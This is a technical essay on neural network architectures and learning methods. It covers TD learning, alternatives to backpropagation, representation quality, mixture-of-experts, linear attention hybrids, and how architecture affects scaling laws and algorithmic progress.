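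The factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of −1 for each minute on the road and predicts a ten-minute trip, so $V(s)=-10$. After one minute it reaches a roadblock and predicts 14 more minutes. With $\gamma=1$, the surprise is $-1-14+10=-5$. If the robot stores a separate value for each situation and $\alpha=0.1$, it changes its estimate for the starting point from −10 to −10.5 without waiting until it arrives.

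In August 2025 Sutton outlined a fuller design, the OaK architecture. The agent would keep updating its choice of actions, its value estimates, its model of the world and the features it uses to describe a situation. It would also learn a separate step size for every weight, so that well-established knowledge changes slowly and uncertain knowledge quickly. When it found a useful feature, it would set itself the task of producing that feature, learn a skill for doing so, and plan with the skill as if it were a single action. Sutton presented OaK as a vision, and it depends on networks that can learn continually without deteriorating.

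Ordinary networks tend to lose their ability to learn during very long training. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, continual backpropagation, in *Nature* in 2024. It still trains the network by backpropagation, but it also repeatedly picks a few little-used units, gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output hardly changes at first.

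Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied in October 2025 that animals do not start from nothing either. A newborn zebra can run within hours because evolution has already given it much of the ability, and he regards training on internet text as a crude substitute for evolution. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which gives them a kind of experience. This only partly answers Sutton's objection, since the weights normally stay fixed once people start using the model. One practical reason for fixing them is that developers test a model before they release it, and the results would be less informative if the model kept changing.

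### Training without backpropagation

All three proposals still use gradient descent. Ndea uses a trained network to guide its search, V-JEPA 2 is a transformer, and continual backpropagation adds resets to the usual method. A defender of current methods can therefore accept much of the criticism and treat it as advice on how to use neural networks. Chollet's proposal is the hardest to treat this way, because the finished model would be a program and the network would only help find it.

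Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation in the 1980s, told Axios in 2017 that he was "deeply suspicious" of it and suggested starting again. By 2023 he thought it might be a better learning method than the brain's.

Backpropagation first runs the network forwards and stores every layer's output. It then passes an error signal backwards, from the last layer to the first:

$$\delta_l=(W_{l+1}^{T}\,\delta_{l+1})\odot f'(a_l)$$

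Here $\delta_l$ measures how the loss would change if the inputs $a_l$ to layer $l$'s units changed, $W_{l+1}$ is the next layer's table of weights, and $f'$ is the slope of the units' response. Computing $\delta_l$ requires first computing $\delta$ for every later layer, and the backward signal needs the same weights as the forward one. Brains do not appear to work like this. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, point out that researchers in the 1980s had a more biologically plausible learning rule, the one used in Boltzmann machines, but adopted backpropagation because it trained networks much more efficiently.

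Several newer rules try to give each layer something it can compute from nearby information:

- **Predictive coding** lets each layer predict the activity of the next. With the input and the correct answer held in place, the network first adjusts its activities to reduce the prediction errors between layers. Each layer then changes its weights using only its own error and its own input.
- **Equilibrium propagation** lets the network settle twice, once freely and once with its output pulled slightly towards the correct answer. The weight between two units changes in proportion to $(s_i^{\beta}s_j^{\beta}-s_i^{0}s_j^{0})/\beta$, where $s^{0}$ and $s^{\beta}$ are their activities without and with a pull of strength $\beta$. If the product rises from 0.20 to 0.24 under a pull of 0.1, the weight increases in proportion to 0.4.
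- **The forward-forward algorithm**, which Hinton proposed in 2022, replaces the backward pass with a second forward one. Each layer learns to produce large activities for real examples and small ones for false examples, such as an image with the wrong label.

Alternative learning rules match backpropagation only on fairly small tasks. In a 2024 benchmark by Luca Pinchetti and colleagues, predictive coding did about as well as backpropagation in convolutional networks of up to seven layers, on small images with up to 200 classes, but did worse in deeper networks. In 2025, Francesco Innocenti and colleagues trained predictive-coding networks with more than 100 layers on simple classification tasks. Axel Laborieux and Friedemann Zenke reported in 2022 that equilibrium propagation matched backpropagation on ImageNet, with images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Hinton's forward-forward networks matched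 it on handwritten digits, with an error of about 1.4%, and did somewhat worse on small colour photographs. None of these rules has been used to train a leading language model.

Computers can also search for such rules. Deny (2026), in *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, builds each layer's loss from simple products of quantities available at that layer, and fits the products' coefficients so that the layers together reduce the overall loss. The method worked on small networks with minimal datasets.

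Alternatives to backpropagation might not lead to more capable models even if they succeed completely. Equilibrium propagation computes the same gradient as backpropagation would for the same network, in the limit where the outputs are pulled only weakly toward their targets, so the two would learn roughly the same thing. It could, however, make learning more efficient on hardware that settles physically into an equilibrium. Forward-forward differs more from backpropagation because each layer has its own objective, but this has not improved accuracy so far.

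### Two networks that draw the same skull

Loss measures only a network's outputs, so it can miss differences in how the network produces them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) looked for such differences in networks from Picbreeder, a former website where people bred pictures. Visitors saw 15 images, chose the ones they liked as parents, and received mutated offspring. A small network generated each image by taking each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returning a colour. The evolutionary algorithm changed both the weights and the wiring, and visitors didn't have to aim for a particular picture.

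Kumar and colleagues took a skull that visitors had bred this way and converted its network into ordinary layers. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights, using SGD, to reproduce the skull. The copy looked identical. Because the input is a position in the picture, they could also display each inner unit's activity as an image. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted through later layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The SGD network was a patchwork that became symmetric only at its output.

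Changing one weight in the evolved network opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink. In the SGD network, changing single weights only distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's organisation "fractured", because it represents the same regularity in several unconnected places, and "entangled", because features that should be separate affect each other. The results were similar for images of a butterfly and an apple.

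They suspect that language models have the same problem. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 instead of 9 for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 gets both right, perhaps because its knowledge of addition has become unified, or perhaps only because it has seen enough examples to cover both cases. Researchers cannot tell which from outputs alone, so the hypothesis is hard to test on large models.

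The skull comparison shows that two networks can share an architecture and an output and still differ greatly inside. It is much weaker evidence that gradient descent causes the difference. Kumar and colleagues cite an older experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm, aimed directly at Picbreeder images without human selection, produced more bloated networks than the originals. Aiming at a fixed target may therefore contribute more to poor internal structure than the method of changing the weights. The skull's ancestors became symmetric, then face-like, before any looked like a skull. The set-up also favours the evolved networks a little, because each target picture came from a compact evolved network, so an orderly way of drawing it had to exist. Each network also draws only one picture, which is very far from what a language model does.

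Other researchers think the training method matters less. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that the randomness of SGD plays only a limited role in how well networks generalise. He says simple solutions that generalise well take up much more of the space of possible weights than other solutions do, so training tends to find them. This is compatible with the skull result if he means accuracy on new examples, because a network can be accurate and still be hard to adapt.

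Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the inner organisation affects later learning. Their simplest case is the function

$$|x|=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$$

They built one network by hand so that both halves of the V shape ran through shared weights, and trained others by SGD. They then retrained every network on positive $x$ only, moving the slope gradually from 1 to 0.25 and back 20 times, and checked how much each had forgotten for negative $x$. The hand-built network forgot much less. Its advantage disappeared when the new target was an unrelated sawtooth, and it forgot more when the slope changed in one jump. Evolved networks also forgot less than SGD networks when the new pictures suited their structure, but retraining on a skull with an X painted across one side damaged both.

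In the same work, gradient descent built better-organised networks when the researchers gave it a suitable loss. Penalising asymmetric internal activity during the initial training reduced later forgetting by 47% on one butterfly task. But the researchers knew in advance that symmetry mattered, and Lehman and Stanley have no general way to discover such regularities.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, try to learn the regularities instead. They train a second network to compress and rebuild the inner activity of the first, and reward the first for activity that is easy to compress. On the butterfly, this produced visibly more regular inner patterns. They also trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, where a network typically fits its training examples early and solves new ones only much later. The added reward let it reach 99% accuracy on new examples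 in about a twelfth as many steps as with a standard penalty on large weights alone. The saving in compute must be smaller, because the second network needs training too. Lehman and Stanley, who also worked on the paper, had raised the possibility that good representations might need an open-ended search like that of Picbreeder, which Stanley helped to create. They now think that gradient descent with a better loss may be enough.

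## The view that current networks can keep improving step by step

Lehman and Stanley conclude that gradient descent may be enough if researchers give it a better loss. This fits a more optimistic view of the whole field. On this view, researchers can get from today's networks to much better ones by adding compute and replacing one part at a time, as they have done for years.

### General methods and more compute

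*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computation work best in the end, by a large margin. Researchers usually treat their compute as fixed, so they build in what they know about the problem. This helps at first, but compute gets much cheaper over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, and a method that can use more of it then overtakes the specialized one.

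The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode a human understanding of chess. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, in programs that learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

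If Sutton is right, the exact architecture may matter little as long as it is general and can make use of more compute and data. The researcher Zachary Lipton told Goldblum and colleagues in 2023 that people had somewhat overstated the role of architectures. He suspected that an equally large effort on something like a traditional recurrent network could have achieved similar results. He gave most of the credit to parallel computing, web-scale data and better training routines, though he accepted that transformers have computational advantages.

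*The Bitter Lesson* is good evidence for general methods over hand-built knowledge, but it gives little guidance on which general method is best. In speech recognition, hidden Markov models beat systems built on human knowledge, then lost to deep learning, which relied even less on human knowledge and used even more compute. So a general method can lead for decades and still give way to a very different one. Sutton ended the essay by asking for agents that can discover things as people do, rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered. A model trained on human text contains a great deal of what people have discovered, which helps explain why Sutton doubts that language models are the right foundation.

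### Convergence between networks

Architecture would also matter less if different networks ended up learning the same thing. Changing the design would then affect the resources needed for training more than what the network learns.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different objectives, data and types of input are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the idea with the example of a photograph of a dog and a caption describing it, which are both partial observations of the same scene. Two models that get better at inferring what produced their inputs should therefore develop similar representations.

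One can test this with, say, 1,000 captioned photographs. A vision network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each caption. One then finds each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. If a beach photograph and its caption share three neighbours, that item scores 0.3, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues found that agreement between models tends to increase as they become more capable.

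Part of that increase comes from the way researchers measure it. Some measures compare the whole pattern of similarities at once, and these tend to rise with the size of the network. For one common measure, centred kernel alignment, two networks that output unrelated random noise score approximately

$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $d$ is how many numbers each network produces per item. With 1,000 items, the score is 0.09 for $d=100$ and 0.80 for $d=4{,}000$, although the networks have nothing in common.

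Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling how items in one network were paired with items in the other, then measuring how far the real agreement exceeded the agreement on shuffled data. Most of the global convergence disappeared. Networks still agreed on which items are close neighbours, even between vision and language, but not on the distances between them. For example, two networks may both place a beach near a harbour but differ on how near. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates these two kinds of agreement more carefully and also finds that the structure of relations converges more than the geometry.

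*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) says that even the remaining agreement may partly reflect chance correlations, and recommends looking at what networks do with their representations in particular tasks. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across types of data but finds no good reason to conclude that they are converging on an underlying reality.

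Convergence is fairly weak evidence that no better design exists. The networks in these comparisons mostly learned by gradient descent from overlapping collections of text and images, so they might converge because their designs and training are similar. Two architectures could also learn to represent the same inputs as similar while one used ten times as much compute.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

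The best argument for step-by-step improvement is that engineers have already replaced much of the transformer. The transformer itself came partly from such steps. Kyunghyun Cho told Goldblum and colleagues that it was the culmination of three decades of best practices, including gradient descent, attention, normalisation and shortcut connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer.

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the small ordinary network that follows attention with many such networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A router, which is also learned, scores the experts, and the layer adds up the outputs of the best-scoring ones:

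$$y=\sum_{i\in T(x)}g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here $T(x)$ is the set of experts that the router selects for input $x$, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i(x)$ is its weight in the sum. This lets a model have far more weights than it uses for any one input. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced a model with 2.8 trillion weights that selects 16 of 896 experts for each token, so only 104 billion weights, or 3.7%, are active at a time. The computers that run it still have to keep all the weights in memory, and the training method has to stop the router from sending most tokens to a few experts.

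Kirouane (2026), in *Does the Mixer Matter?*, measured the benefit on very small Greek-English models, repeating each main comparison with three random seeds. Replacing the ordinary networks with 16 experts lowered the loss on new text by 0.079 for Greek and 0.112 for English, with almost the same number of active weights. The English improvement lowers perplexity by about 11%. However, training took 44% more processor time, which the count of active weights does not reflect. Going from 16 to 32 experts lowered the loss by another 0.022 for Greek and 0.031 for English and took less than 1% more time.

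### How linear attention works

Attention is harder to replace. Linear attention, which the Dragon Hatchling also uses, leaves out the softmax. The output at token $t$ is then

$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}(k_i^Tq_t)\,v_i=\Big(\sum_{i\le t}v_ik_i^T\Big)q_t$$

The second step works because $k_i^Tq_t$ is a single number, so it can go after $v_i$, and the query is then the same in every term. The sum in brackets doesn't depend on the query at all. The layer can keep it as a running table $S_t$ and add one term for each new token:

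$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^T,\qquad o_t=S_tq_t$$

This is a recurrent network whose hidden state is a table. Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026) explain in *Linear Attention Architectures* that a more general version first passes the queries and keys through a function chosen to imitate the softmax.

The work in full attention grows with the square of the text's length, whereas a linear attention layer does the same amount of work for every token. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a linear attention head in Kimi K3 keeps one table of 128 by 128 numbers. An ordinary attention head with keys and values of length 128 would have to store 256 numbers for every token. At about a million tokens, it would store 268 million numbers instead of 16,384 and do about 8,000 times as much arithmetic to process the next token.

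The table saves memory by mixing its entries. For example, suppose each key is two numbers and each value is one. Storing the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 3 under (0, 1) gives the table (5, 3). These keys are perpendicular, so the layer can recall both values exactly. Storing 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8) then changes the table to (5, 3) + 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (11, 11), and looking up (1, 0) returns 11 instead of 5.

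The delta rule reduces this interference. Before writing, the layer looks up what the table already returns for the new key, and adds only the difference between that and the new value. Here the table returns 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4, so the layer adds 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) and gets (7.76, 6.68). The new key now correctly returns 10. The old key (1, 0) returns 7.76 instead of 5, so its error has fallen from 6 to 2.76. A table for keys of length 128 has room for at most 128 perpendicular keys, so a long text will produce some interference under any update rule.

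The delta rule can correct one entry at a time, but it cannot clear out a whole topic once the text has moved on. Gating does this by shrinking the old table before each update. Gated DeltaNet combines the two:

$$S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-\alpha_tS_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^T$$

The layer computes $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$, both between 0 and 1, from the current token. The decay $\alpha_t$ works like the LSTM's forget gate. If it stayed at 0.99, an entry would keep 37% of its strength after 100 tokens and almost nothing after 1,000. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention learns a separate decay for each part of the key, so it can keep some kinds of information while dropping others. Mamba-2 has the decay but not the delta rule. It belongs to a related family, state-space models, which grew out of equations for systems that change over time.

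An LSTM's gates depend on its own last output, so training must go through a text one word at a time. In these newer layers, the gates depend only on the current input and the update is a linear function of the old table, so training can process a whole chunk of text at once. This removes the main practical weakness of older recurrent networks.

### Hybrids

A fixed-size table still can't store every earlier token separately. If a user asks for a serial number that appeared 200,000 tokens ago, the linear layers may have mixed it up with other tokens. Hybrids therefore keep some attention layers, which can look up individual tokens, and use linear or recurrent layers for the rest to reduce computation. Zyphra, a company that trains hybrids, says that linear layers do slightly worse on some tasks but need much less arithmetic and memory, and that a model doesn't need full attention in every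 layer.

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared a hybrid with 48 billion weights, 3 billion of them active, to a model that used only attention. Trained with the same recipe, the hybrid did better on every task evaluated. It cut the memory for stored keys and values by up to 75%, about what one would expect from replacing three in four attention layers. At a million tokens, it generated text up to six times as fast.

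Kirouane found much smaller differences in quality. A model that alternated linear and attention layers had a lower loss on validation text than the attention-only model in both Greek and English with all three seeds, but only by about 0.01 to 0.02, and training took about 18% more processor time. The models read only 2,048 tokens at a time, which is too short for linear attention to save much. With three linear layers for each attention layer, there was no consistent difference. In a single run with no attention at all, the loss was worse by about 0.10 for Greek and 0.06 for English. So the mix of layers made little difference as long as the model kept some attention, but removing attention entirely raised the loss by about as much as adding experts lowered it. Cerruti and colleagues also found, at 350 million weights, that hybrids generally reached a lower loss than models with only linear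 layers, although the hybrids trained more slowly.

Several leading open models are now hybrids. The layer counts in the table come from *LLM Architecture Gallery*, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka.

| Model (2026) | Total weights | Linear or recurrent layers | Attention layers | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) | 2.8 trillion | 69 | 24 | 3:1 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash (October) | 560 billion | 63 | 9 | 7:1 |
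| GLM-5.3-Flash (August) | 320 billion | 34 | 11 | 3:1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B (August) | 27 billion | 48 | 16 | 3:1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (June) | 550 billion | 48 | 12 | 4:1 |

Hybrids are still a minority. Raschka counts 138 models in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, some of them variants of one another. Of these, 23 combine attention with linear attention and eight combine it with Mamba layers, for a total of 22%. Only one, xLSTM 7B, has no attention.

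DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, Mistral Large 4 and MiniMax M3.1-Flash use attention throughout but reduce its computing requirements in other ways. Mistral Large 4, for example, uses sparse attention, which keeps an entry for every earlier token but reads only the 2,048 that look most relevant. The model can still recall text exactly if it picks the right tokens, but the number of stored entries still grows with the length of the text. GLM-5.3-Flash had 34 linear layers, while GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, has none, so the method varies even within a single model series. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses linear layers for three quarters of the work and sparse attention for the rest.

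In mid-2023 the independent researcher Gwern Branwen listed dozens of attempts to get round the quadratic cost of attention, including linear attention and state-space models, and concluded that none had replaced standard transformers in more than a few niches. Even in late 2025, Raschka wrote in *Beyond Standard LLMs* that the largest and most capable open models still used forms of the original attention. Since then, linear attention has become a working part of very large models because of better update rules and the decision to keep a few attention layers. Its early failures were poor evidence of how well it could eventually work, which is a reason to be careful about dismissing other architectures that haven't succeeded yet.

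Kimi K3 shows how far such changes can go. Besides experts and linear layers, it has attention residuals, which let each layer choose which earlier layers to draw on instead of adding them all up equally. One change can also make another possible. Because K3's recurrent layers already register word order, it can do without the position codes that the original transformer needed. Moonshot AI estimates that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, but this figure includes gains from better data and training methods. Raschka points out in *Hybrid Attention* that a whole model's results cannot be credited to the hybrid design unless a test changes only that design.

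### The current pace of progress

As of November 2026, two widely used measures showed no slowdown in progress. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

These results are strong evidence that current methods are still improving. They are weaker evidence of progress in architecture, because both measures test complete systems, which can also improve when developers use more compute, collect better data or train them more on tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI and Anthropic also do not publish the full designs of their leading models, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the progress came from changes to the transformer.

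### Could there still be a better distant design?

Current networks can improve quickly whether or not a better architecture exists. Researchers were still getting better results from the LSTM when the transformer appeared, so the rate of improvement in recurrent networks gave no sign that a better architecture was possible.

Researchers can turn a transformer into a hybrid by changing one design choice, the type of layer that mixes information between tokens. If the hybrid is better under the same training recipe, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues found, then the attention-only transformer was not a local optimum in the narrowest sense, because a single design change improved it.

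However, all the hybrids may lie in the same region of the design space. They still pass tokens through a stack of layers, compare queries with keys or something very similar, and learn by gradient descent. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka notes how similar GPT-2, from 2019, still looks to DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4, and asks whether the field is "simply polishing the same architectural foundations". Kimi K3 has moved further from GPT-2 than those models, but a long series of improvements can still end at a poor local optimum. The changes researchers made are also the ones that happened to improve results quickly. A design that improves results only after two changes that make them worse would not appear in any of these models.

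Preetum Nakkiran, whom Goldblum and colleagues also interviewed, doubted that transformers are the best possible design, because engineered systems are rarely optimal unless they reach a physical limit. People are still improving the car, for example. This is a good reason to expect better architectures, but a series of small improvements could be enough to reach them. Max Welling expected gains from scale to run out when data become scarce or very large models too expensive, and thought that researchers would then find architectures with better built-in assumptions. If he is right, researchers might not see the benefits of a different design while adding compute still improves results.

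## Does a different architecture change how performance grows with compute?

Testing two architectures at one size shows which is better at that size. Leading laboratories train models with far more compute than anyone uses to test a new idea, so they also need to know whether the gap will grow, shrink or reverse as compute increases. If all good architectures improve at the same rate, a new one can save at most a fixed share of the compute, and the field loses little by refining existing architectures. If some improve faster than others, the best architecture for large models could perform worse than existing ones in every test its inventors can run.

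### Scaling laws and compute-equivalent gain

When researchers train one kind of network with more and more compute $C$, and divide that compute sensibly between a larger model and more data, the loss usually follows a simple curve:

$$L = E + aC^{-\alpha}$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains however good the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is the reducible loss. The constant $a$ sets its level, and the scaling exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls as compute grows. With $\alpha=0.05$, ten times the compute lowers the reducible loss by 11%, and halving it takes about a million times the compute. With $\alpha=0.07$, those figures are 15% and about 20,000 times.

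A better method can change this curve in two ways. It can lower $a$, so that reaching a given loss takes a fixed fraction of the compute it did before, or it can raise $\alpha$, which makes the curve steeper, so that the fraction of compute saved grows with the size of the training run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates both with simple graphs.

Researchers measure the saving as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat it as a function $f(C)$: the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ does as well as the old method with compute $C$. If the two methods share the same $E$ and $\alpha$, the gain is the same at every size:

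$$f=\left(\frac{a_{\text{old}}}{a_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Matching a small reduction in loss takes much more compute. With $\alpha=0.05$, lowering the reducible loss by 10% is a gain of 8.2, meaning the old method would need 8.2 times as much compute to reach the same loss. If the old method levels off before it reaches the new method's loss, no amount of compute is enough and the gain is undefined.

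### Curves that cross

Suppose the incumbent has an exponent of 0.05 and a challenger has 0.07, but the challenger's constant is three times as large. Both have the same irreducible loss. They do equally well when

$$aC^{-0.05}=3aC^{-0.07},\qquad\text{so}\qquad C^{0.02}=3\qquad\text{and}\qquad C=3^{50}\approx7\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The alternative architecture outperforms the current one only above the crossing point, the amount of training compute at which the two perform equally well. Training takes roughly six FLOP per weight per token, so the crossing point is nearly three times the compute needed to train a 7-billion-weight model on 6 trillion tokens.

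| Incumbent's compute (FLOP) | Challenger's reducible loss at the same compute | Compute-equivalent gain of the challenger |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 31% higher | 0.02 |
| $10^{20}$ | 19% higher | 0.08 |
| $10^{22}$ | 9% higher | 0.29 |
| $7\times10^{23}$ | equal | 1 |
| $10^{26}$ | 9% lower | 4.1 |

At $10^{18}$ FLOP, the challenger needs 47 times as much compute as the incumbent to reach the same loss, so most people would drop it. The new architecture hurts performance until compute also increases, just as the new architecture in the table of eight designs hurt performance until the hardware also changed.

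Someone who tested at both $10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ FLOP would see the challenger catching up, from 31% behind to 19%. Predicting when it will overtake is much harder. With the gap at $10^{18}$ still 31%, the curves cross at about $5\times10^{22}$ FLOP if the exponents differ by 0.025 instead of 0.02. If they differ by 0.015, the crossing is at about $6\times10^{25}$ FLOP, which is more than a thousand times as much compute. So small tests can show that a challenger is improving faster, but we can't use them to predict with much confidence whether it will win at a size anybody will train.

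### The LSTM and the transformer

Gundlach and colleagues looked for this pattern in the field's history. Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms produced a total gain of a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's group wanted to know which inventions it came from.

They started with ablations, which swap one component of a model for an older version to measure its effect. On a transformer with 3.6 million weights, they measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The largest gain came from moving normalisation (a step that rescales the numbers passing through the network) from after each layer's main operation to before it, which cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. Using AdamW, a variant of Adam, instead of SGD cut it by a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding word positions by 1.44, and a newer activation function by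 1.17. The compute needed differed by less than 5% between learning-rate schedules, which vary the step size during training.

These gains do not multiply. If they did, four changes made since 2017 would together have made a transformer 3.55 times as efficient, but a transformer with all four was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with none. With the switch from an LSTM included, the expected gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might do worse than it did in the Model T. The components of a mature design suit each other, so a new component looks worse when swapped in alone than it would in a design built around it. This is a reason for caution about any test that puts one new part into a transformer.

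All these inventions together gave less than a 10-fold gain on a small model, so most of the estimated 22,000-fold gain was still unexplained. The group then trained three kinds of network at many sizes and fitted a scaling law to each, with the irreducible loss fixed at 1.9.

| Network | Scaling exponent $\alpha$ | Constant $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Transformer with older components | 0.089 | 74.9 |
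| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, and the LSTM's is clearly lower. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The modern transformer also has the larger constant, as in the invented example. But if its fitted curve and the LSTM's are extended to lower compute, they cross near $10^{13}$ FLOP, about a thousandth of the smallest compute used in the fits, so researchers did not have to work through a long period in which the transformer was worse.

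Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves forwards to $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, their estimate for a notable model in 2023. At that size, they put the total gain since the LSTM at 3,360. Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer accounts for a factor of 352. Another 3.7 comes from a better division of compute between weights and data: an influential 2020 recipe increased the number of weights much faster than the amount of data, and a 2022 recipe known as Chinchilla increased both about equally. Everything else contributes 2.6. Because factors multiply, one compares their logarithms, and the first two make up

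$$\frac{\log(352\times3.7)}{\log 3{,}360}\approx88\%$$

of the total. Only the first is a change of architecture, and it makes up 72% by itself.

If these numbers are roughly right, refining the transformer mostly shifted the curve, while replacing the LSTM with the transformer made it steeper. That would support the view that the large gains come from rare design changes. Gundlach and colleagues also say there may be algorithms that do worse at small scale but better at large scale, though they did not find one.

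The evidence is weaker than the precise figures suggest. The largest transformer had 29 million weights and the largest LSTM 20.5 million. The models read only 128 tokens at a time, and the LSTM's error signal travelled back through only 32 of them, so the LSTM had little chance to learn longer dependencies. It had a single layer, like some of the best recurrent models of that size, and a two-layer version did worse. But nobody knows the best way to build an LSTM a thousand times larger. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each architecture and say better settings could narrow the gap. If a tuning problem gets worse as models grow, its effect is indistinguishable from a lower exponent.

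The 2023 figure also lies about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version of the work, objected that the LSTM runs stopped below $10^{17}$ FLOP. When Gundlach and colleagues kept the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP and changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The direction of the result is more believable than its size. In 2021, Droppo and Elibol had also found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs in models of speech sounds.

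Measured algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with mixture-of-experts layers. Compared with an LSTM, the series gains about 63% in efficiency every year, but compared with an ordinary transformer, it stays twice as efficient throughout. Training larger models can therefore show up as rapid algorithmic progress for years after a field's last important invention.

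That constant 2 may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two scaling studies in which the gain from experts grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7 at $10^{22}$ FLOP and the other a gain of 20 at $10^{20}$, so they disagree widely on its size. But adding experts changes only one part of the transformer, so if the gain grows, small architectural changes, too, can make performance improve faster with compute.

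### Whether the exponent comes from the data

Other researchers have found that architecture hardly affects the exponent. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) measured how error falls as the training set grows, in several domains. Better architectures and optimisers lowered the curve, but all the models for a given domain had the same slope. According to Gundlach and colleagues, *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) found that the exponent changed little across architectures for machine translation.

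*Learning Curve Theory* (2021) shows how data alone could set the slope. It describes a learner that only memorises, so it makes mistakes on items it has not yet seen. Some items are common and many are rare. If their frequencies follow a power law with exponent $\alpha_z$, the error falls as the number of examples to the power $-\beta$, where

$$\beta=\frac{\alpha_z}{1+\alpha_z}$$

For $\alpha_z=1$, halving the error takes four times as many examples. For $\alpha_z=0.1$, where rare items matter much more, it takes about 2,000 times as many. The formula has no term for how good the learner is. The model is deliberately unrealistic, and real networks generalise to items they haven't seen, but it helps explain why very different networks trained on the same text might improve at the same rate.

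These findings conflict with those of Gundlach's group less than they appear to, because the two groups measured different exponents. A fuller scaling law separates the number of weights $N$ from the number of training tokens $D$:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha_N}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

If one divides compute between the two in the best way, the reducible loss falls with compute at the exponent

$$\alpha=\frac{\alpha_N\,\beta}{\alpha_N+\beta}$$

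An architecture could leave $\beta$ unchanged and still raise $\alpha$ by making better use of additional weights. With $\beta=0.22$, raising $\alpha_N$ from 0.12 to 0.22 would raise the compute exponent from about 0.08 to 0.11. Perhaps the LSTM's problem was that it made poor use of additional weights, since its hidden state has to summarize the whole text in one list of numbers, however many weights the network has. Gundlach and colleagues did not fit the two terms separately, so this is only a guess.

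Data also affects progress more directly. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained combinations of model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, newer data brought a gain of 12.0 and newer recipes a gain of 3.7, judged by scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. All the recipes were transformers, so the study shows how little compute six years of refining that design saved at that size, but it did not test other designs. Patel and Han warn against dismissing the refinements, because many were meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small runs do not reveal.

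### Ten architectures compared across sizes

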